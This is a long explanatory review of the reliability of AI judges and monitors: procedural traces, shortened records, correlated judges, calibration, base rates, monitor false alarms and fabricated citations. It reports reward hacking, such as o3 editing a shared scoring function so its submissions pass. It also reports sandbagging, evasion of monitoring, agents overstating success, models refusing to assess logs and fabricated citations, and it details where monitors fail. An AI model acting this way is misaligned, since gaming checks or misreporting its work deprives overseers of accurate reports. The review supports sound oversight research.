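Judges often receive an agent's account of how it reached its answer, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call a procedural trace in *Beyond Accuracy*. The agent may write that it checked every requirement, but the trace is only the agent's own claim. Chen and colleagues tested whether such traces make model overseers too trusting.

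Each of their 19 tasks was to find a restaurant that met several criteria, such as price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or failed exactly one criterion, and the overseer could always see a customer review that revealed the failure. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same but varied the trace from none at all to a long one that included a special check of one criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, that check falsely confirmed the failed criterion. Five models produced 4,551 usable judgments.

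The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of trace detail, but three of the models rejected correct work much more often when the trace was long. Labelling each review with its restaurant's name reduced this problem, as the table of wrongful rejections shows.

| Overseer | No trace | Longest trace | No trace, labelled reviews | Longest trace, labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
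| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, a stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. That reason disappeared once the reviews had labels, but longer traces still led to more rejections. Overseers often rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed one of the criteria. Rejection rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels, and neither trend was statistically significant. Qwen's average confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected work (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted it (94.9), so it was not a useful warning of wrongful rejections.

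Chen and colleagues conclude that longer traces made the overseers more suspicious without reducing their ability to tell good work from bad. The evidence that this ability held steady is weak. In the tests without labels, the miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, a difference of about four judgments out of 285. Those four judgments are much of the reason measured ability stayed steady while wrongful rejections rose from 39% to 60%. On these figures, a missed error would have to be about fifteen times as harmful as a wrongful rejection for the longer traces to be worthwhile.

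These results seem to conflict with Liu and Gao's, since an assurance made judges stricter in one study and more lenient in the other. The experiments differed in at least two relevant ways. Chen and colleagues told the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong, whereas Liu and Gao presented the notes as exact. The restaurant errors were easy to see, while a missing check in C code may not be. Neither study varied both the source of the assurance and the difficulty of the error, so it is unclear which matters more. Either way, a judge doesn't need the agent's self-praise to assess its work, so a designer can leave it out or label it as the agent's claim.

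### What a shortened record leaves out

Long session records are expensive to judge, so systems often shorten them. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took records from four benchmarks and gave seven models both full and shortened versions. They then counted how many verdicts that were correct on the full record became wrong or unusable:

- **Merged steps:** 31.0% of correct verdicts were lost when one broad action replaced several smaller ones and their results.
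- **Delegated work:** 30.9% were lost when the judge saw only the result that another agent returned.
- **Compacted history:** 20.3% were lost when a marker replaced part of the earlier history.

The last test removed history instead of summarising it in prose. A good summary might preserve more correct verdicts, but a misleading one could do more harm than leaving the history out.

The judges' instructions affected the kind of failure. These figures are for merged steps.

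| How the judge worked | Became wrong | Became unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cited evidence and assessed whether it was sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cited evidence, then audited its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct method lost the fewest verdicts but gave the most wrong ones. An unusable verdict is often safer for a reviewer than a wrong one, because it can show as unresolved. The comparison between methods is approximate, since each started with a different set of correct verdicts.

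Restoring the missing material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 22.5% to 33.1%. Restoring the names of the actions but not their contents recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring everything recovered 73.6% to 82.5%.

Asking the judges again recovered some of the lost verdicts, which suggests that inconsistent judging caused some of the losses. The study counts only verdicts that started out correct, so it includes random changes from right to wrong but not from wrong to right. The 31% figure therefore probably overstates the effect of shortening. But restoring the full contents helped far more than asking again, so the missing evidence clearly mattered too. A system that sends judges a shortened record should keep the original and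 let them retrieve the relevant part.

### Two judges that read the same stale source

Agents don't always act on evidence in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model made these classifications, and the researchers had no measure of how well people would agree with them. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and succeed.

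Wang and colleagues define the probability of false acceptance as the chance that work is wrong multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts wrong work:

P(false acceptance) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes are wrong and the judge accepts 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 20 wrong changes, so the probability that a change is both wrong and accepted is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. If the judge also accepts 95% of the 900 good changes, it is right 93.5% of the time overall, even though it accepts one in five wrong changes.

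A company might add a second judge and require both to approve. The chance that both miss an error is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If the second judge also misses 20% of errors, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, the two together miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%, or four of the 100 bad changes. But if both judges read the same test log, which dates from before the agent's last edit, the second may accept 90% of the bad changes that the first accepted. Together they then miss 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%, so 18 bad changes get through, compared with 20 for the first judge alone. The reviewer sees two approvals, but the second adds almost no new evidence.

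The same problem arises when the agent and a single judge rely on the same source. The agent reads the old log and reports that the tests pass, and the judge reads the log and confirms the report. A judge from another company won't help if it sees only the same log. Rerunning the tests on the final code would provide a new source.

Wang and colleagues cite Zanolini's study of monitors that approve payments, in which every attack that reliably fooled the monitors worked through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

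## What does a model's confidence score tell a reviewer?

In the invented coding case, the model judge called the edit to the test file legitimate, with a confidence score of 0.92. A reviewer may read this as a 92% chance that the edit is legitimate, but whether she is right depends on how the system produced the number. At least four kinds of number could look the same on her screen.

| Number | How it could come to 0.92 | What it establishes |
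|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The judge writes "0.92" after its verdict | What the judge wrote |
| Token probability | Code reads the probability that the judge gave to the word "legitimate" | How strongly the model favoured that word |
| Agreement across runs | The judge assesses the edit 25 times and calls it legitimate 23 times | How repeatable the verdict is |
| Measured error rate | The judge was wrong about 16 of 200 earlier edits, so it was right about 92% | How often the judge was right about those edits |

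The token probability looks the most scientific. A model gives each possible next word a raw score, or logit, and code turns the logits into probabilities. With two possible words, A and B, the formula is:

p(A) = e^(logit of A) ÷ (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B))

If A's logit is 2.44 higher than B's, p(A) is 0.92. The arithmetic is exact, but its input is the model's own preference, so the result is a computed fact about the judge and only advice about the edit. The same is true of agreement across runs, because a judge can repeat the same mistake many times, as the consistent but inaccurate judge in PROBE did.

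Only the measured error rate comes from comparing the judge's verdicts with something outside the model, so it is the only computed fact about performance among the four. With 16 errors in 200, the judge's accuracy on edits like those tested is probably between 87% and 95%, but its accuracy on other kinds of edits is unknown. The rate is also an average over easy and hard edits, so it doesn't give the chance of error on the particular edit under review.

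### Calibration

A score for an individual case is useful as a probability if it is calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains that about 80% of the cases a judge scores at 0.8 should be correct. Testing this requires a set of cases with known answers, grouped by score.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's estimates of its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model resolved nine of them.

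| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A calibrated model with these estimates would have resolved about 54. Researchers usually summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of cases in each row. Here it is about 0.51. Another common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and the model's 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

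Open conjectures are an extreme test, and a judge reading a session record may be better calibrated. But the example shows why calibration alone isn't enough. If the model had put its chances at 10.3% for every conjecture, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the scores to choose which conjecture to try first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant score that equals overall accuracy.

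### How well calibrated are model judges?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. They measured each judge's confidence in three ways: from what it stated, from token probabilities, and from agreement over ten runs. The best-calibrated judge, Qwen3-235B, was right 77.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 11.8 percentage points for its stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 18.0 points. Three of the weaker judges had far larger errors on all three measures.

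| Judge | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, token probability | Error, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 64.6 | 68.9 |

Neither of the computed numbers was reliably better than asking the judge. However, the accuracies look odd, because random guessing would pick the right answer from a pair half the time. The scoring evidently required more than one correct pick, which may explain part of the measured overconfidence. The models are also at least a year old.

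Calibration depends on the task as well as the judge. Afrin and Shihab had 13 judges score answers in eight areas, including mathematics, summarization and programming, and checked whether a correction fitted in one area worked in another. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, adjusts all of a judge's scores with one setting, T, by replacing the odds behind each score with their T-th root. A score of 0.92 means odds of 11.5 to 1. If T is 2, the odds become 3.4 to 1 and the score becomes 0.77.

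Fitting T on 16 labelled cases from the new area did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a similar correction borrowed from another area. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labelled cases from that task, unless it makes assumptions about how the tasks are related. In the coding case, the company would therefore learn more from 16 edits judged by its own engineers than from a vendor's calibration chart. The evidence comes mainly from small models. Twelve of the 13 judges had nine billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

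Results for recent models are more mixed than Tian and colleagues' figures suggest. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions forecast football matches, and their averaged probabilities broadly matched how often each result occurred. The models also separately rated their overall confidence. Their favoured result occurred in 73.1% of the forecasts with the highest ratings and 49.8% of those with the lowest, so the rating helped to sort forecasts even though it wasn't a probability. Good calibration may be easier in football, since a forecaster quickly learns from the historical record how often favourites lose.

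The share of an answer's checked claims that pass an external verifier can be a better guide than the model's stated confidence. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared the two on 958 answers about chemistry and materials. Without correction, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.139, and the share of passed checks had an error of 0.093. The difference is modest, and the share of passed checks was itself overconfident, but a reviewer can look up which claims failed.

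### Why a good ranking is not a probability

Studies of monitors usually report a different measure, AUROC. It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor gave every bad session 0.97 and every good one 0.96, its AUROC would be 1, yet a reviewer who read 0.96 as a 96% chance of misconduct would be wrong every time. For the same reason, temperature scaling can change every score without changing the AUROC. The model that was so overconfident about conjectures had an AUROC of 0.714, so its scores were of some use for deciding what to try first.

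Two models with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false alarms at the same cut-off. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a good score without doing the intended task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both had an AUROC of 0.960, but at a cut-off of 0.5, Gemini flagged 2.2% of the clean work and Grok flagged 9.4%. Grok's results lacked one of the six data sources, so the comparison is approximate, but a company that switched from Gemini to Grok because their AUROCs matched could have had about four times as many false alarms. GPT-5 Nano's scores were generally high, and it flagged 35.3% of the clean work. A separate cut-off for each model would help, but setting one requires labelled cases.

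### How often models guess

A confidence score is most useful when the judge doesn't know the answer, and models differ widely in whether they admit this. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures it with a test of factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%.

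The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, gets 177 wrong and declines the other 123. Its hallucination rate is 177 ÷ 300, or 59%, but only 177 of its 877 answers (20%) are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra in fact had the second-highest accuracy on the test. A judge built on a model that tends to guess may call an edit legitimate when the right verdict is "unresolved", but recalling facts and reading session records are different tasks, so the rates may not carry over.

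Even a measured rate should be reported with its definition and date. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's self-published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2% and the 59% describe different models on different tests, so comparing them is of little use.

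### When bad sessions are rare

A monitor's error rates don't directly give the chance that a flagged session is bad. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, of which 50 involve misconduct. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and falsely flags 5% of the good ones. It therefore flags 45 bad sessions and about 498 of the 9,950 good ones.

P(bad | flagged) = 45 ÷ (45 + 497.5) ≈ 0.083

About 8% of the flags are right, so a reviewer has to open 12 flagged sessions on average to find a bad one. The monitor is still informative, since a flag raises the chance of misconduct from 0.5% to 8.3% and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.05%. But a reviewer who knows only that the monitor "catches 90% with 5% false alarms" could easily think nearly every flag is right. A reviewer who sees eleven false alarms for each real case may also stop looking closely.

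Those error rates are realistic. In October 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent sessions on software and research tasks. METR used it to test monitors that receive instructions but no special training. The best had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad sessions.

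METR reported these results on the 2,690 sessions that people had reviewed, of which 1,676 (62%) contained some labelled behaviour. In a collection like this, 97% of the flags from a monitor with the rates in the example would be correct. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT aren't base rates, and the share of bad sessions in real use is usually much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 sessions that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task.

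The table applies the same monitor, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, to 10,000 cases of each kind.

| Setting | Share that is bad | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in Occamy-1.0's audit | 0.09% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| The invented company | 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Severe overselling in Zhang's sessions | 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Any unfaithful claim in Yang and colleagues' work reports | 37% | 3,330 | 315 | 91% |
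| The reviewed part of MALT | 62% | 5,607 | 188 | 97% |

Yang et al. and Zhang both drew on SWE-chat, so the difference between 37% and 2% comes in large part from how strictly they defined a bad case. A company could make a larger share of a monitor's flags correct by looking for a broader kind of fault, but it would then be reviewing many trivial ones.

### Newer monitors and the false-alarm problem

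Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also used, and with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one session that every monitor flagged, OpenAI's o3 had noticed that it shared a code library with the program grading it, and had edited the scoring function so that everything it submitted would pass. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the logs. An oversight system would have to record such cases as unresolved.

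The high figure for reward hacking may come from GPT-5 rather than a newer model, so it doesn't show that monitors have improved since 2025. The sandbagging figure is hard to apply to real use because METR created most of its sandbagging examples by instructing a model to underperform and then removing mentions of the instruction from the model's reasoning. METR also suspects that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a session record.

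Hall and Thompson mainly warn that false alarms multiply as a company tries to catch every case. Better detection can't solve this. If the invented company's monitor caught all 50 bad sessions, the share of its flags that were correct would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise it to 31%. *hacktrace* (2026) reports that, with false alarms at 1%, the best detectors caught 91% to 98% of the shortcuts agents took in programming tasks. But one detector that caught 92% overall caught only 71% where the agent could edit the tests, as it can in the coding case.

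Hall and Thompson conclude that current monitors are unsuited to settings where nearly every bad case must come to light, and extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second use relies on a correction for the monitor's known errors:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the invented company, the formula gives (0.05425 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.5%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate on the company's own sessions is really 4.5%, the monitor flags about 493 sessions, and the formula, still using 5%, gives a negative share. The estimate works well for common behaviour, but for rare behaviour the company has to know its false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes thousands of sessions that people have confirmed as good.

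A reviewer can't take the rate from a benchmark, because error rates vary too much from one collection to another. The four strongest models that Quan and colleagues tested on every source were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two collections of long sessions with tools, than on the others. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a far worse result on a small sample, where a judge that was given the task, the session record and the outcome missed 65% of the reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. This is worse than random guessing, which suggests that the sample contained many misleading cases. The judge also lacked the events logged by the host machine and the record of where each score came from.

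Developers can reduce false alarms through training. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings when their reward depended on how concerning a finding looked. Comparing pairs of investigations gave a sounder reward, but keeping false alarms low also required training on models with no hidden problems. When such models made up half of the training, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms.

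Detection figures alone would not have revealed that problem. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that the best AI checkers of policy research went from catching about 30% of planted errors to 99% in eighteen months. But planted errors can only show how often a checker misses an error. Someone has to examine the checker's other complaints to find out how many are justified.

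### What displayed confidence does to people's trust

People judge a model's reliability from its wording as well as its scores. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the model's default explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant tasks, by contrast, longer traces made model overseers more suspicious, so a display that suits a model overseer may not suit a person.

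Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers sounded uncertain. People's estimates moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In this experiment, the model's internal confidence was informative, and the new wording conveyed it to people.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

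Numerical scores have a less consistent record. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether a person's income exceeded a threshold, with help from an AI's prediction. Showing the AI's confidence led people to rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. But their decisions didn't become more accurate, because knowing when to doubt the AI helps only if the person can do better in those cases. A reviewer of the edited test file is better placed than these participants, since she can open the file or have someone rerun the original test.

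All of this assumes that the score deserves some trust. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave people scores that were systematically too high or too low. People had difficulty noticing this and made worse decisions. In a second experiment, the researchers told people how well calibrated the AI was. This helped them spot a badly calibrated AI, but they then relied on it too little, and their decisions were no better. Telling reviewers that a score is badly calibrated is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it, and the company with the 0.92 would do better to test its judge on edits whose outcomes it already knows.

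## What does a citation prove?

The judge in the invented coding case could support its verdict with a citation as well as a confidence score. Suppose it calls the edit to the test file legitimate and cites line 1,482 of the session record, where the agent wrote, "The old test expects behaviour that the ticket told me to change." The reviewer can look up that line, but the citation raises five separate questions, and code can answer only two of them.

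| Question | In the coding case | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** is there such a source? | Does the record have a line 1,482? | Code |
| **Quotation:** does the source contain the quoted words? | Do they appear in that line? | Code |
| **Support:** does the passage back the claim? | Do the words show that the edit was legitimate? | Judgment |
| **Reliance:** did the model use the source? | Did the line lead the judge to its verdict? | Experiments on the judge |
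| **Omission:** did the model leave out contrary evidence? | Do other lines count against the verdict? | A search of the record, then judgment |

The company holds the whole record here, so code can easily check that a cited passage exists and is quoted accurately. The code should search the original record, since line numbers may change when a system shortens it. An exact quotation can still mislead by leaving out a qualification. If the agent's sentence had continued "but I haven't read the ticket", the judge's shorter quotation would still pass the check, so the display should include the neighbouring text.

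Line 1,482 is weak evidence for the verdict because it contains only the agent's claim. The company's ticket would be better evidence, but someone would still have to decide whether it covers this test.

To test whether the judge relied on the cited line, the company could remove it and rerun the judge several times, since verdicts vary even when the input stays the same. If the share of "legitimate" verdicts falls, the line probably influenced the judge. If the share stays the same, the judge may have ignored the line or found the same reason elsewhere. To look for omissions, the company could use code to list every line that mentions the test file. Those lines might show that the agent failed four times to make the original test pass before editing it. The failures would look bad, but they would also have happened if the test really was out of date.

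### How often models invent sources

Checking that a cited work exists is much harder when a model can cite anything ever published. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often models cite works that do not exist. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model.

The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation at all. Twelve open-weight models answered them without web search. They came from three families, each with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three later versions from successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Every model answered each question under four prompts:

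- a neutral prompt
- a request for at least two academic citations
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than citing wrongly
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
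| Neutral | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| At least two citations requested | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking for a long answer raised the post-trained models' rate only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the increase. The base models seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they were careful. One of them cited something in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version in its family. Naboulsi later added three models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations.

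Post-training raised the estimated rate on questions about obscure works from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the rise came in the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

The rise was not steepest for obscure works, although Naboulsi had predicted it would be, because a model is least likely to know the right citation for them and so most likely to invent one. The twelve models gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With all fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking but that the study doesn't prove it. Post-trained models follow instructions more readily, so they may invent sources simply because the prompt asks for some.

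Another experiment shows how training could reward the habit. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without any data on whether the sources existed. It scored the final model's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the scoring model was mainly rewarding quantity. Quantity also affects the main results, because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one.

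The study also shows that it is hard to check with code alone whether a cited work exists. Lookups in five databases agreed with a person's labels on only 23 of 50 citations, partly because a work that is missing from a database may still exist. Lookups can also confirm citations that a person would reject. In a later sample, the person agreed with only 12 of the 20 citations that the databases had confirmed. Someone must also decide what counts as a match. Naboulsi treated a real work cited with the wrong year as real, and a real title cited with another work's authors as fabricated.

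Naboulsi therefore had a model judge with web search review the citations that the lookups did not confirm. Agreement on the 50 citations rose to 96%, but answering "real" every time would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the combined system's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, against 54.6% for always answering "real". The share of citations the judge called fabricated also rose from 36.9% to about 49% partway through the study, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi was also the only person who labelled citations. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the effect of asking for citations is too large for these problems to explain easily. The gap between the two groups' responses to the request was 33.5 percentage points under the original scoring procedure and 47.8 after Naboulsi corrected for the faulty confirmations.

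All the models had 72 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may not apply to frontier systems or to judges that are given the session record. A company that instructs its judge to cite evidence should still check that every cited line exists. It should also let the judge answer that it found no evidence. When Naboulsi's prompt allowed uncertainty, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

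### Real sources with invented quotations

In a letter to a New York bankruptcy judge on 18 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised for errors in an emergency motion, including some that AI had invented. Before the firm's lawyers can use generative AI, they must complete two training modules, in which the firm tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm conceded that its lawyers did not follow its AI policy for this motion, and that its separate citation review also missed the errors. Lawyers from an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found some of them.

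The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, counts around three dozen errors, a number of them seemingly imagined passages from real cases. The firm's list mixes AI errors with human ones, so it can't provide an error rate for the AI. It does help to show which errors code could have caught:

- **A quotation.** The motion quoted a court as finding that conduct had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The correction substitutes different quoted words from the same decision. Searching the decision for the original words would have exposed the error.
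- **A reference.** Another correction changes a case's volume from 503 to 543 and its year from 2014 to 2016. A lookup would catch this only if the old reference did not lead to another real decision with the same name.
- **A description.** The motion described one ruling as "granting discovery", and the correction describes it as finding that service of a subpoena was proper. To catch this, someone has to read the ruling.

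The firm relied on people remembering to check. A filing system that failed closed could have rejected any document with an unmatched quotation, whether or not anyone had followed the policy.

A database of errors like these grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, according to Mukunda (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, although some of that growth may reflect closer attention. Courts may treat an invented quotation from a real case as less serious than an invented case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that one firm argued against sanctions partly because the cases it cited were real and only two quotations were invented. The judge agreed that sanctions were unnecessary.

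A writer can also pass a quotation check by removing the quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer's corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A quotation check would then have nothing to test, so a system that checks quotations should also report which claims have no quotation.

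### How often the source supports the claim

A citation can link to a working page on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. Code extracted each citation, paired it with the sentences it appeared to cover, and tried to open the link. A model judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim.

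| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Only the first column of percentages contains computed facts. All of these models now have successors, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% for support, well below Opus 4.5.

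Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't contain it. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the code applied it to every uncited sentence before it. The writer may have meant it to cover only the last sentence, so the support figures are probably somewhat too low.

When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searches, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links still worked and pages were still on topic more than 92% of the time. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too much material. Longer reports may also contain more sentences per citation, which the pairing rule would penalise. Neither a working link nor a long list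 of searches is good evidence that the sources support the claims.

Other tests give quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark by Du and colleagues in which the source supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The systems and scoring rules also differed. On the DRACO benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. A company can't take its own judge's rate from a benchmark, just as it can't take a monitor's error rates from one.

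### Citations added after the answer

A model can choose a source while writing a sentence, or a second step can search for sources after the text is finished. Saxena and colleagues, cited by Onweller and colleagues, compared the two methods and found a consistent trade-off between how many claims receive a citation and how many citations are correct.

A source found after a claim is made may still support it, and that may be enough for someone checking a historical date. But the source can't have been the reason for the claim, and because the search starts from the finished answer, it's likely to favour pages that agree. If the judge in the coding case had first accepted the agent's explanation and then looked for a line to cite, the reviewer would learn where to find one supporting line but not what had persuaded the judge.

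Citing a source while writing doesn't prove that the model relied on it either. Qian and Ge (2026) point out in *From Output Quality to Auditability* that the reasons a model gives need not reflect how it reached its answer.

Code can sometimes rule out reliance, though. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies research systems in which a planner and several researchers pass material to a writer. Annotators compare each sentence of the final report with everything the writer received. Each researcher numbers its own sources, so source 3 may be a different page in each set of notes. A sentence may also come from the plan, which usually has no citations, or from only a source's title.

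If a system logs everything it gives a model, code can check whether a cited passage was in the input. Suppose a judge cites line 1,482 but received a shortened record that omitted it. The judge could not have based its verdict on reading that line, even if the line exists in the full record and the quotation matches. Finding the line in the input would show only that the judge could have used it.

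### What citations do to readers' trust

Citations can reassure readers who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant to the answer or drawn at random from other people's questions.

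The system found even the relevant citations by submitting GPT-4's finished answer to a web search and attaching the top results, so the model had not relied on any of them. Participants still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, and they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

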